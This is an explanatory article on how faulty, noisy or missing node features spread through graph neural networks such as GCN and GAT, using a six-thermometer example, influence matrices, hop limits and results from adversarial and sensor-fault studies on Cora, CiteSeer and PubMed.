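# How graph neural networks degrade when a few nodes send noisy or missing features, and when attention limits the damage

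## What does a graph neural network do with its neighbours' features?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a graph, which consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of them. Scientific papers joined by citations form a graph, and so do traffic detectors, with edges between those on neighbouring stretches of road. Each node has a node feature, a vector of numbers that describes it. For a paper these might be word counts, and for a detector its readings over the past hour.

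The usual task is node classification. The model gets the whole graph, the features of every node and the correct class of a few nodes, and predicts the class of the rest. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) sorted papers by subject using only 20 labelled papers per subject. An ordinary classifier would use only each paper's own words, but a graph neural network also mixes in the words of papers linked to it by citations, on the reasonable assumption that papers cite others on the same subject.

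Mixing in neighbours' features improves predictions, but it also exposes each node to its neighbours' bad data. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in highway detector networks. Forecasting all detectors jointly cuts the mean squared error by 39% to 63% compared with forecasting each one from its own history. But when a detector fails, the software fills in a default value, typically that detector's average, and the model treats it as a reading. Forecasts then get worse even at working detectors. On one network, the joint model's advantage at the healthy detectors fell from 42.9% to −7.4% once half of the network had failed, so ignoring the neighbours would have been better. The forecaster pools all detectors into one shared summary and does not pass data along roads, so the figures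 do not carry over to graph neural networks, although the damage spreads in much the same way.

### One layer of averaging

A node's degree is the number of edges it has, and a hub is a node with many more neighbours than most. Most graph neural networks give every node a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, so that its own feature is combined with its neighbours' features. The degrees below count the self-loop.

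A layer is one round of mixing. Write $x_i$ for the feature of node $i$, $N(i)$ for its neighbours including itself, and $d_i$ for its degree. One layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN) computes

$$x_i' = \phi\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} c_{ij}\, W x_j\Big), \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_i} \quad\text{or}\quad c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}.$$

$W$ is a trained matrix shared by all nodes, and $W x_j$ is the message that node $j$ sends. The weight of that message at receiver $i$ is $c_{ij}$. The layer adds up the weighted messages and applies $\phi$, a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, $x_i'$, is node $i$'s input to the next layer. After the last layer, the softmax function turns each node's numbers into a probability for every class. Kipf and Welling used two layers in most of their experiments.

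The weight $1/d_i$ makes the sum a plain mean. Theoretical work often uses it, for example *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks* (2022). Kipf and Welling used $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, which also gives less weight to messages from high-degree senders.

A graph of six nodes shows the difference. A hub *h* is connected to *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*; node *d* is also connected to *e*; and all six nodes have self-loops. The nodes represent thermometers in one building, where the true temperature is about 20°C throughout. With $W = 1$ and $\phi$ as the identity function, the layer only averages. The table shows one step with the weights $1/d_i$, first with every thermometer working correctly and then with *h* stuck at 70°C.

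| Node | Averages over | Degree | Reading | After one step | After one step, *h* stuck at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | *h, a, b, c, d* | 5 | 20 | 20.2 | 30.2 |
| *a* | *a, h* | 2 | 18 | 19.0 | 44.0 |
| *b* | *b, h* | 2 | 22 | 21.0 | 46.0 |
| *c* | *c, h* | 2 | 20 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| *d* | *d, h, e* | 3 | 21 | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| *e* | *e, d* | 2 | 19 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

After one layer, the broken thermometer at the hub has a smaller error than its healthy neighbours because it averages its own reading with four good ones. Nodes *a*, *b* and *c* each average their own reading with only the hub's, so they take on half of its 50-degree error. Node *e* is unaffected until a second layer passes it the error through *d*.

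With the weights $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, the error at *h* is again 10 degrees, but the error at *a*, *b* and *c* is 15.8 instead of 25, and at *d* it is 12.9 instead of 16.7. But the weights at a node no longer add up to one, so even with all thermometers working, the step gives 28.4 at *h* and 15.3 at *a*. The result is only loosely an average, and its scale depends on the node's position in the graph.

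Neither formula for $c_{ij}$ uses the nodes' features, so a neighbour gets the same weight whether it sends a reading of 70 or 20. Training doesn't change this, because it adjusts only $W$.

### Weights that depend on the features

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, kept the weighted sum and replaced the fixed weight with one that the layer computes from the features. Their graph attention network (GAT) first gives every neighbour an attention score, then turns the scores into shares, and then adds up the messages:

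$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(u^{\top}[\,W x_i \,\|\, W x_j\,]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad x_i' = \phi\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, W x_j\Big).$$

The sign $\|$ joins the receiver's and the sender's transformed features end to end in one vector. Multiplying by $u$, a second set of numbers learned in training, reduces that vector to a single number. LeakyReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and multiplies a negative one by 0.2. The middle formula is another softmax, taken over neighbours. It exponentiates each score to make it positive, then divides by the total, so the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ at each receiver sum to one. In practice a layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own $W$ and $u$, and joins their results.

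GATv2, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proposed in *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?*, differs only in the score:

$$s_{ij} = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[\,x_i \,\|\, x_j\,]\big).$$

Here $W$ acts on the pair of features together, and the nonlinear step comes before the multiplication by $u$ instead of after it. This change lets the ranking of neighbours differ between receivers. Under the GAT score the ranking is the same for every receiver, which matters when the faulty node is a hub.

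Node *a* in the six-node graph has two scores, one for itself and one for *h*. If they are equal, each gets a weight of one half, and attention gives the plain mean. If *a*'s own score is higher by 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and with the hub stuck at 70, node *a* ends the step at about 24 instead of 44. If the score for *h* is higher by 2, node *a* ends at about 64. The result depends on $u$ and $W$, which were trained to classify the training nodes, and on the hub's incorrect feature.

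A faulty feature enters a GCN layer only through the message. Before $\phi$ is applied, its effect on a receiver is just the error transformed by $W$ and multiplied by a known weight. In an attention layer, the faulty feature enters through both the message and the score, and because the weights sum to one, changing one neighbour's weight also changes the others. When the faulty node is the receiver, its bad feature enters every neighbour's score.

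### Why averaging helps, and what it cannot remove

Averaging over neighbours makes sense only if the neighbours resemble the node. Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, and *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) notes that many graph neural networks implicitly assume it. The simplest measure, edge homophily, is the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) treats values of 0.5 or more as typically high. The fraction can be misleadingly high when one class is very large, because even random edges would then mostly join nodes of the same class. Adjusted homophily, which *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) sets out, subtracts the fraction expected from random wiring and rescales the result, so that random wiring scores 0 and a graph with no cross-class edges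 scores 1.

Under homophily, averaging neighbours' features reduces noise for the same reason that averaging repeated measurements does. Vinas and Amini (2024), in *Sharp Bounds for Poly-GNNs and the Effect of Graph Noise*, illustrate this with an ideal graph in which edges join only nodes of the same class. Every feature is +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. When the features of a node's $d$ neighbours are added up, the class signal grows to $d$ because every neighbour contributes the same value, while the noise grows only to about $\sqrt{d}$ because the errors partly cancel. Dividing by $d$ gives a signal of 1 and noise of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with 25 neighbours the noise falls to about a fifth of its original size.

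A single large error does not cancel in the average, because no other error is large enough to offset it. Suppose 24 of the 25 neighbours have ordinary errors and the last is off by 50. Dividing the 50 by 25 leaves a shift of 2, which is ten times the remaining noise and twice the class signal. In general, with $d$ neighbours, a single error outweighs the averaged noise when it exceeds $\sqrt{d}$ times the usual error of one node. Having more neighbours therefore reduces the damage to a receiver, but no finite number protects it from arbitrarily large errors.

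The gain from one averaging step also depends on the graph. According to *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2021), it grows with the average degree, but averaging can do harm when the edges are very unreliable and the features are good, because it replaces a node's own clear signal with a mixture of both classes.

### What can be wrong with a feature

A faulty node is one whose edges are intact but whose features are wrong, random or missing. Studies differ in how they alter the features, how many nodes they alter, and when they do it. Results from one setup are often cited as evidence about another.

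The mildest fault is noise, which adds a random error to the true value. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, add Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the features. A random feature is unrelated to the true one. *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* (2025) produces such features by shuffling the entries of a node's vector. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms*, distinguish noise that affects the whole feature from corruption that ruins some entries and leaves others reliable.

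A layer cannot multiply a missing feature by $W$, so something must fill the gap first, often a zero or the average over other nodes. The layer then treats the filler like any other number. Unlike with noisy features, the operator usually knows which entries are missing. The gaps need not be random. *Drop the mask! GAMM* (Serrano, Jeudy and colleagues, 2026) describes social networks where people on the fringe, whose nodes have few neighbours, leave more of their profiles blank, and others where the well-connected people at the hubs do.

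People can also falsify features deliberately. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (Yoon et al., 2025) gives fake user profiles and fake product reviews as examples. Researchers also search for the most harmful change to measure how exposed a model is, and such attacks on node features are one subject of *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2026). A worst-case perturbation gives a bound on the damage, but researchers can learn little from it about the damage a broken sensor usually does, or about an adversary from a test with random faults.

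Feature noise is global when every node has it and isolated when only a few do. The distinction matters because, as the calculation with 25 neighbours shows, averaging works well against global noise that is independent from node to node, but poorly against an isolated large error. Experiments often fall between the two. The shuffling study randomises none, half or all of the nodes, and half is far from isolated. The position of the faulty nodes also matters. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which covers weather sensor networks, allows for faults scattered at random and for faults in a cluster of neighbouring sensors. A cluster is worse for averaging because a receiver inside it may have no good neighbours left, and errors with a common cause may all have the same sign.

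Finally, the effect of a fault depends on whether it is present during training. If it is, the model can adapt $W$ and $u$ to it, or learn a misleading pattern from it. If the fault first appears at test time, as in the noise tests of Guo and colleagues, the model's weights have been fitted to clean data. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) mentions the reverse case, in which historical training data come from old, failure-prone sensors and test data come from new ones that rarely fail. Keeping training and test faults separate takes some care on citation networks, because the standard procedure lets the model see the features of all nodes during training, including the test nodes. Corrupting the dataset before training therefore exposes the model to the test nodes' faults during training as well.

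### Wrong edges are a different problem

Structure noise consists of edges between nodes that do not belong together. In the thermometer example, a false edge might connect *a* to a thermometer in a cold store across the street. That thermometer's reading is correct, but *a* should not receive it. This differs from the case where *h* is stuck at 70, in which the edge is valid and the reading is wrong. The remedy for a false edge is to put less weight on that one link, whereas a faulty node calls for less weight on everything it sends.

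*Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines both quantities exactly in a contextual stochastic block model, a random graph model used to prove theorems. Each node belongs to one of two classes. An edge appears with probability $p$ between nodes of the same class and $q$ between nodes of different classes, and each node's feature is a single Gaussian number with mean $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, depending on its class, and standard deviation $\sigma$. Feature noise is then $\sigma/\mu$, and structure noise is $(p+q)/(p-q)$. If same-class edges are three times as likely as cross-class edges, structure noise is 2; if they are one and a half times as likely, it is 5. Every node draws its error from the same distribution, so feature noise in this model is always global, and a theorem about the model does not by itself show what effect a single broken node will have.

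Experiments support treating feature noise and structure noise separately. When Guo and colleagues deleted half of all edges, DeepWalk and Node2vec, two older methods, lost an average of 9.63 and 9.84 points of accuracy, but feature noise cannot affect them because they use no features. Of two newer pretrained models, LLaGA held up better against noisy features than against lost edges, while UniGraph2, according to their summary, did the opposite. Structure noise also covers different faults, since deleting an edge removes a message and adding a false edge introduces a misleading one. Brody and colleagues found GATv2 more robust to noise than GAT, but they tested false edges, not faulty features.

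In practice, false features and false edges can have a common origin. For example, In and colleagues describe a user whose fake profile attracts followers who would otherwise have had no interest, so the false feature leads to false edges. By the definition above, such a user is no longer just a faulty node, because the edges are not intact.

### Three citation networks

Most experiments in this field use Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, which are citation networks of 2,708, 3,327 and 19,717 scientific papers, respectively. Edges are citations, and classes are the papers' subjects. Each feature corresponds to a word from a fixed list. In Cora and CiteSeer it is a one or zero showing whether the word occurs in the paper, while in PubMed it is a weighted word frequency, as *A Binary Classification Social Network Dataset for Graph Machine Learning* (2025) describes.

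| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation links, without duplicates | 5,278 | 4,552 | 44,324 |
| Average degree, without self-loops | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Words in the list | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Share of feature entries that are zero | 98.7% | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Edge homophily | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted homophily | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The link counts and the adjusted homophily come from Serrano and colleagues, the shares of zeros come from Ferrini and colleagues, and the edge homophily follows from the edge counts in *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (2023). All three networks are strongly homophilous, and averaging works best on such networks. By contrast, Texas, a 183-node network that Serrano and colleagues also use, has an adjusted homophily of −0.43, so neighbouring nodes are less alike than they would be by chance.

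The average degrees in Cora and CiteSeer are low. For a typical paper in Cora, a layer that uses plain averaging combines about five vectors, including the paper's own, so one bad neighbour contributes about a fifth of the result. In CiteSeer it contributes more than a quarter. Nearly all the feature values are already zero, so blanking out a paper's words changes only a small part of its vector. For sensor readings, however, replacing a measurement with zero can be a very large error.

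## How far does one faulty node's error spread?

Most graph neural networks have two or more layers, and each layer after the first passes some of a faulty node's error to new nodes and some back to nodes that already have it.

### The influence matrix

Let $M$ be the table of averaging weights, with $M_{ji} = 1/d_j$ if $i$ is node $j$ itself or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Row $j$ lists the shares that make up node $j$'s average, so it sums to one. Leave out the nonlinear function $\phi$ for the moment. Each layer then multiplies the features by $M$ and by a trained matrix, $W_1$ in the first layer and $W_L$ in the last. If node $i$'s feature is wrong by $\delta_i$, node $j$'s output is wrong by

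$$[M^L]_{ji}\; W_L \cdots W_1\, \delta_i .$$

The product of trained matrices is the same for every pair of nodes, so the positions of the two nodes matter only through $[M^L]_{ji}$, the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ of $M^L$. The matrix $M^L$, which is the product of $L$ copies of $M$, is called the influence matrix.

Each entry sums the contributions of all $L$-step routes an error can take from $i$ to $j$, counting a self-loop as a step. In the six-node thermometer graph with two layers, the hub's error has two routes to *a*. It can stay at *h* in the first layer and cross to *a* in the second, which contributes 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.10, or cross first and then stay at *a*, which contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The entry is therefore 0.35, which is also the probability that a random walk starting at *a* is at *h* after two steps, if each step chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours.

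The table gives the whole influence matrix for two layers. Each column shows where an error of size 1 at one node ends up.

| Receiver | Error at *h* | at *a* | at *b* | at *c* | at *d* | at *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| *a* | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| *b* | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| *c* | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |
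| *d* | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| *e* | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With the hub stuck at 70°C, 50 degrees too high, nodes *a*, *b* and *c* are 17.5 degrees too high after two layers, *d* 8.9, *e* 8.3 and the hub 20.3. After one layer, *a* was off by 25 degrees and the hub by only 10. The second layer reduces the error at *a* by averaging it with the hub, whose error had already fallen to 10 degrees, but the hub's error grows because its neighbours pass the error back.

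A faulty node's error affects a receiver more when the receiver has few neighbours. Nodes *a* and *d* both have an edge to the hub, but *d* picks up half as much of the hub's error because it also has an edge to *e*. Node *e* is two edges from the hub but picks up almost as much as *d* because it has only one neighbour. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives the same rule for false edges in a one-layer GCN, where low-degree receivers are the easiest to shift. It uses Kipf and Welling's weights, which in the thermometer graph lower the hub's effect on *a* from 0.35 to 0.22 and raise *a*'s effect on the hub from 0.14 to 0.22.

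### What the formula assumes

Real networks include $\phi$, usually ReLU, so an error travels along a route only if the route is active, meaning that all its units have positive values. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) assumes that every route is active with the same probability. On average, the blocking then shrinks all entries by the same factor, so the relative influence of two nodes is still the ratio of their entries in $M^L$.

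The assumption is doubtful for at least two reasons. Whether a unit is on depends on the features, so routes through nodes of one class may be open more often than routes through nodes of another. The formula also comes from a derivative, so it describes small changes, but a large error can itself switch units on or off. Derivatives suit word features especially poorly because a word is either in the paper or not. In *Reachability is not enough*, Bianchi (2026) handles such data by replacing a node's feature with another permitted value and recording how far the output moves.

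Xu and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat simplifying" but found the result close to what trained models do. They drew heat maps of influence in GCNs with two, four and six layers, trained on Cora, and these looked similar to the random-walk probabilities. They compared only a few example nodes by eye, so the finding supports using the matrix to see roughly where an error spreads, but not to predict its size at a particular node. The matrix is even less reliable for graph attention, because the weights in $M$ change when the faulty feature changes.

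### When a shifted number becomes a wrong prediction

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the second-highest, and an error changes the prediction only if it closes the whole gap. An error that favours the winning class leaves the prediction unchanged.

Suppose each thermometer triggers an alarm when its average after two layers exceeds 35°C. With the hub stuck at 70, the averages are 40.4 at *h* and between 37 and 39 at *a*, *b* and *c*, so all four give false alarms. Nodes *d* and *e* stay below the threshold, at about 29 and 28. If the hub sticks at 45 instead, every error halves and the highest average is 30.2, so there are no false alarms. Small errors can therefore spread widely without changing any decisions, and a modest increase can then change several at once.

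Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) observed the difference between shifts and flips in the experiments in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. They added one fixed noise vector to the features of a few selected nodes and gradually made it stronger. The classification loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct answer, rose in a straight line over a wide range. This suggests that the derivative-based formula remains usable for fairly large errors. The share of misclassified nodes stopped rising much earlier, partly, they explain, because once one altered node is enough to flip a prediction, altering another node nearby has little further effect.

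### The hop limit

Each layer of a graph neural network moves information across one edge, so an $L$-layer model carries an error at most $L$ hops. This limit produces the zeros in the influence matrix. For example, node *e* is three edges from *a*, so an error at *a* cannot reach it in two layers. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) warn in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that "manipulating one instance might affect all others", even in a model with fixed weights. In the two-layer GCN they study, this can be true only if all the other nodes lie within two edges of the altered one.

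The zeros, unlike the other entries, do not depend on the assumption about ReLU. Bianchi proves that if no path through a model's computation crosses more than $T$ edges, a node's output does not depend on inputs more than $T$ hops away. This holds for any trained weights and any size of error. It also covers graph attention, because an attention layer computes both its scores and its messages from a node and its direct neighbours. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) use the same limit in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* to prove guarantees against faults that replace all of a node's features.

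In a sparse graph, few nodes are close enough to a faulty node to receive its error. If every paper in Cora had exactly four neighbours, a paper could have at most 16 others within two hops, out of 2,708 papers.

More layers let an error travel farther, but most of its influence stays within a shorter distance than the maximum. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's range as the average distance from which a node draws its input, weighted by influence. For node *a* in the thermometer graph, two layers of averaging can reach two hops but have a range of only 0.95. The gap between range and maximum reach widens with many layers, because a random walk often revisits nodes. According to Bianchi, on graphs where walks spread in the ordinary way, $T$ steps of averaging carry most of the influence only about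 $\sqrt{T}$ hops, so doubling the distance takes four times as many steps.

Walks spread much faster in densely connected graphs. Xu and colleagues show this in a Google Plus network with a dense core and sparse, tree-like fringes. A walk that starts in the core soon covers nearly the whole graph, while one that starts in the fringe stays local until it reaches the core, after about five steps, and then spreads quickly. In a dense core, the number of steps before all nodes influence each other almost equally grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. One node's error then reaches every node but is diluted, so if 1,000 nodes share it equally, each receives a thousandth.

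### What carries an error further

The clearest case of one fault doing substantial harm across a whole graph is a fault at a hub. If a hub has 1,000 neighbours with no other edges, every node is within two hops of every other, so a two-layer model can carry an error from any node to all the others. With plain averaging, an error at the hub reaches each neighbour at a quarter of its size, however many neighbours there are. An error at one neighbour reaches the others at about a two-thousandth of its size. Kipf and Welling's weights reduce the hub's effect on each neighbour from 0.25 to about 0.01.

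Some models have components that ignore distance. Bamberger and colleagues list several that researchers have added to let distant nodes interact:

- rewiring, which adds edges between nodes that were far apart;
- virtual nodes, which are artificial nodes with edges to all the real ones;
- fully connected layers, in which every node exchanges messages with every other;
- global attention, in which each node computes attention weights over the entire graph.

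All of these also let a faulty node reach distant nodes directly or in a couple of steps. If the component takes a plain average over $n$ nodes, the faulty node gets a weight of $1/n$. Global attention can give it more, because the weight depends on the faulty feature.

A model that makes one prediction for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, ends with a readout that pools the outputs of all nodes, so every node's error enters that prediction. Similarly, the shared summary in the highway forecaster of Shabanpour and colleagues carries a false value from one detector into the forecasts for all the others in one step.

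Normalisation can also spread one node's error to the whole graph. Some networks subtract the mean over all nodes and divide by the standard deviation, to keep the numbers in a convenient range. In the thermometer example, the hub's false reading of 70 raises the mean of the six readings from 20 to 28.3 and the standard deviation from 1.3 to 18.7. After normalisation, the differences between the five healthy thermometers are about a fourteenth of what they were. This happens only when the model computes the mean and standard deviation from the faulty data. If it uses values stored during training, a fault at test time does not spread this way.

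Faults present during training have no hop limit either, because all nodes share the same trained matrices. If a faulty feature changes $W$, it changes predictions even in parts of the graph with no path to the fault. In an ordinary GCN, however, a faulty node enters the training loss only if it lies within $L$ hops of a labelled node. Zügner and colleagues argue that faults during training are the realistic case for citation networks, so they retrain the model on the altered data. Their experiments change edges as well as features, so the results do not show how much one faulty feature alone would shift $W$.

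Forecasts over many time steps are another exception. If a model predicts the next state of a graph and then takes its own prediction as input, an error can travel another $L$ hops at every step. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) tested this with errors placed one to ten hops deep in chains and in graphs with a few large hubs. Errors spread only to a limited extent in models whose forecasts were stable, and severe spreading occurred mainly in GCN runs that had already diverged.

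### One altered node, one target at a time

The most direct measurement of one node's effect on another comes from *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* by Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020, revised 2022). They trained a two-layer GCN on clean data, then fixed its weights. For each of 1,000 test papers, called targets, they randomly chose another paper near enough to affect it. They then searched for a change to the chosen paper's features that would make the model misclassify the target.

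The search for a worst-case change could alter entries for 1% of the word list in Cora and CiteSeer, which is about 14 words in Cora and 37 in CiteSeer. In PubMed, it could alter 5% of the entries, with a cap on the change to each. The limits for Cora and CiteSeer allow sizeable changes, since an average paper contains only about 19 of the listed words in Cora and about 30 in CiteSeer.

| Accuracy on the targets (%) | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
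|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| One random node within reach altered | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 |
| One random node altered, no direct neighbours | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| Two random nodes altered | 67.8 | 42.2 | 69.9 |
| The target itself altered | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 |

Altering a single node lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on Cora, 20.8 on CiteSeer and 4.2 on PubMed. The drop was largest on CiteSeer, whose papers have the fewest neighbours on average, and smallest on PubMed, whose papers have the most. But the number of neighbours is not the only possible cause, because the attack could also alter the most words on CiteSeer, and the lower accuracy on clean CiteSeer data may reflect narrower margins. The paper's text gives the average drop as 7 points in one place and 11 in another, while its results table gives 9.4. The table's average includes a Twitter network, where accuracy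 fell from 89.1% to 85.5%.

The damage from an altered node shrinks with distance, as the influence matrix predicts. On Cora, altering the target itself lowered accuracy by 27.1 points, while altering a node exactly two hops away lowered it by 4.0. Finkelshtein and colleagues also trained eight-layer models and varied the altered node's distance from one hop to eight. The damage shrank as the distance grew and levelled off at about four hops. They suggest that the surplus layers learn to pass on little of their input. Dilution through repeated averaging would produce a similar pattern. Graph attention and several models designed for robustness also lost accuracy in the single-node test.

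The fall from 80.5% to 71.5% on Cora means that about 90 more of the 1,000 targets were misclassified. Each target had a separate trial with its own altered paper and tailored change, so the fall does not mean that one faulty paper flipped 90 others. A single fault has one fixed value, which may push one neighbour towards the wrong class but leave another unaffected or push it towards the right class.

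A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter a prediction. Earlier certificates treated each prediction separately, as if each node could face a different set of errors in the data. In *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues required a single altered graph to account for all the wrong predictions, and used the hop limit to rule out effects on distant nodes. For a GCN on CiteSeer, this raised the average number of word deletions the certificate covered from 7 to 351. The model was the same, so the increase came entirely from excluding combinations of errors that could not occur together.

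### Random faults instead of searched ones

Finkelshtein and colleagues ran one test without searching for the most harmful feature values, which is closer to how a sensor fails. They set all of the chosen node's features to zero, and accuracy on PubMed fell from 78.5% to 77.8%. That drop is a sixth of the loss from the searched change and about the size of the variation between training runs. Most of PubMed's entries are already zero, so this is a mild fault and the result is weak evidence about sensor networks.

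Recent work on sensor faults mostly disables or corrupts many sensors at once. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) test eight kinds of fault, including drift, noise and stuck readings. When severe, most of these faults affect up to half of the channels. Their main warning is that the forecaster with the lowest error on clean data did not always have the lowest error under faults. This still applies to models that combine sensors, although none of the forecasters they compare is a graph neural network.

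*OmniST* (2026) tests its sensor-network forecaster on real air-quality data from 37 stations. Removing 5, 10 or 15 stations raised the error at the remaining ones by 1.1%, 1.1% and 0.7%. Since the increase did not grow with the number of stations removed, some of it may be chance. The test did not cover faulty nodes that keep sending wrong values, because the removed stations sent nothing.

Shabanpour and colleagues fed false values to their forecaster, and the damage was much larger. With half of the detectors out, the advantage of joint forecasting at the healthy ones fell from 62.8% to 35.8% on one highway network and from 39.2% to 29.1% on another. On a third network, the advantage disappeared altogether. The two studies use different models and data, so comparing them does not prove that a wrong value is worse than a missing one. Neither shows what a single failure would do, because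 even the smallest outage in the highway study took out a fifth of the detectors. The damage also depends on how much a model relies on other sensors. On an electricity network, where joint forecasting gained only 4.4% with everything working, reconstructing the failed channels made no measurable difference.

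## Which nodes do the most damage when they fail?

Which node does the most damage when it fails depends on how damage is measured. The node whose failure changes the outputs most in total may not be the one that causes the most wrong predictions, and a third node may do the most damage to the prediction for a particular target.

### Total influence

The sum of a node's column in the influence matrix measures its effect on the whole graph. For node $i$ in a model with $L$ layers, this total influence is

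$$I_i = \sum_{j} [M^L]_{ji}.$$

If one random walker starts at every node and takes $L$ steps, $I_i$ is the expected number of walkers that end at node $i$. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n$ walkers, so the values of $I_i$ add up to $n$ and their average is always 1.

In the thermometer graph with two layers, the hub's total influence is 1.80, so a 50-degree error there adds a total of 90 degrees across the six outputs. The same error at *a* adds about 38. The table compares total influence with three older measures of centrality.

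| Node | Total influence | Degree | PageRank × 6 | Betweenness | Nodes its error reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 1.80 | 5 | 2.26 | 9 | 6 |
| *d* | 1.17 | 3 | 1.19 | 4 | 6 |
| *e* | 0.76 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 | 3 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.76 | 2 | 0.63 | 0 | 5 |

PageRank also uses a random walker, who usually crosses a random edge but 15% of the time jumps to a random node. A node's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Multiplying by six, the number of nodes, makes the average 1. Betweenness counts the pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through the node, so nodes that bridge parts of a graph tend to score high.

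All four measures rank *h* first and *d* second, but they can disagree in larger graphs. With one layer, a node's total influence is the sum of $1/d_j$ over its neighbours and itself, so a neighbour with few edges adds more. A hub with 100 neighbours that have no other edges has a total influence of about 50. A node in a group of 101 nodes that are all joined to one another has the same degree but a total influence of 1. The difference between degree and total influence fades as layers are added, because in a connected graph a long walk ends at each node with a probability proportional to its degree. In the thermometer graph, total influence approaches 1.88 for *h*, 1.13 for *d* and 0.75 for the rest as layers are added, and it is already close to these limits with two layers.

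Kipf and Welling's weights cut the total influence of the hub with 100 neighbours from 50 to about 7. In the thermometer graph they lower the value for *h* to 1.31 and raise the value for *a* to 0.85.

### The same change at 1% of the nodes

Ma and colleagues (2020) showed that when the same small error is added to any single node's feature, the expected rise in classification loss is proportional to that node's total influence. The proof relies on the assumption about ReLU from the previous section, and it also assumes that a node's position is unrelated to its class and to the mistakes the model tends to make there.

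They then tested whether faults at central nodes do more harm. They altered 1% of the papers in each of three citation networks: 27 in Cora, 33 in CiteSeer and 197 in PubMed. Every altered paper received the same change to 2% of its feature entries. They chose a change that raises the loss on average across the graph, so it was not random noise, but they did not tailor it to individual papers. The methods compared differed only in which papers were altered. All of them excluded roughly the 10% of papers with the most neighbours, on the grounds that an attacker on a social network is unlikely to control a celebrity's account.

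The table gives the percentage accuracy of a two-layer GCN and of JKNetConcat, averaged over 40 random splits of the data. JKNetConcat is a seven-layer network of the kind Xu and colleagues proposed, which joins the outputs of all its layers before making a prediction.

| Altered papers | Cora, GCN | Cora, JKNetConcat | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, JKNetConcat | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, JKNetConcat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
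| None | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| Highest degree | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| Highest betweenness | 79.7 | 60.5 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| Highest PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 | 70.1 | 61.5 | 80.3 | 71.3 |
| Highest total influence | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| Influential and spread out | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

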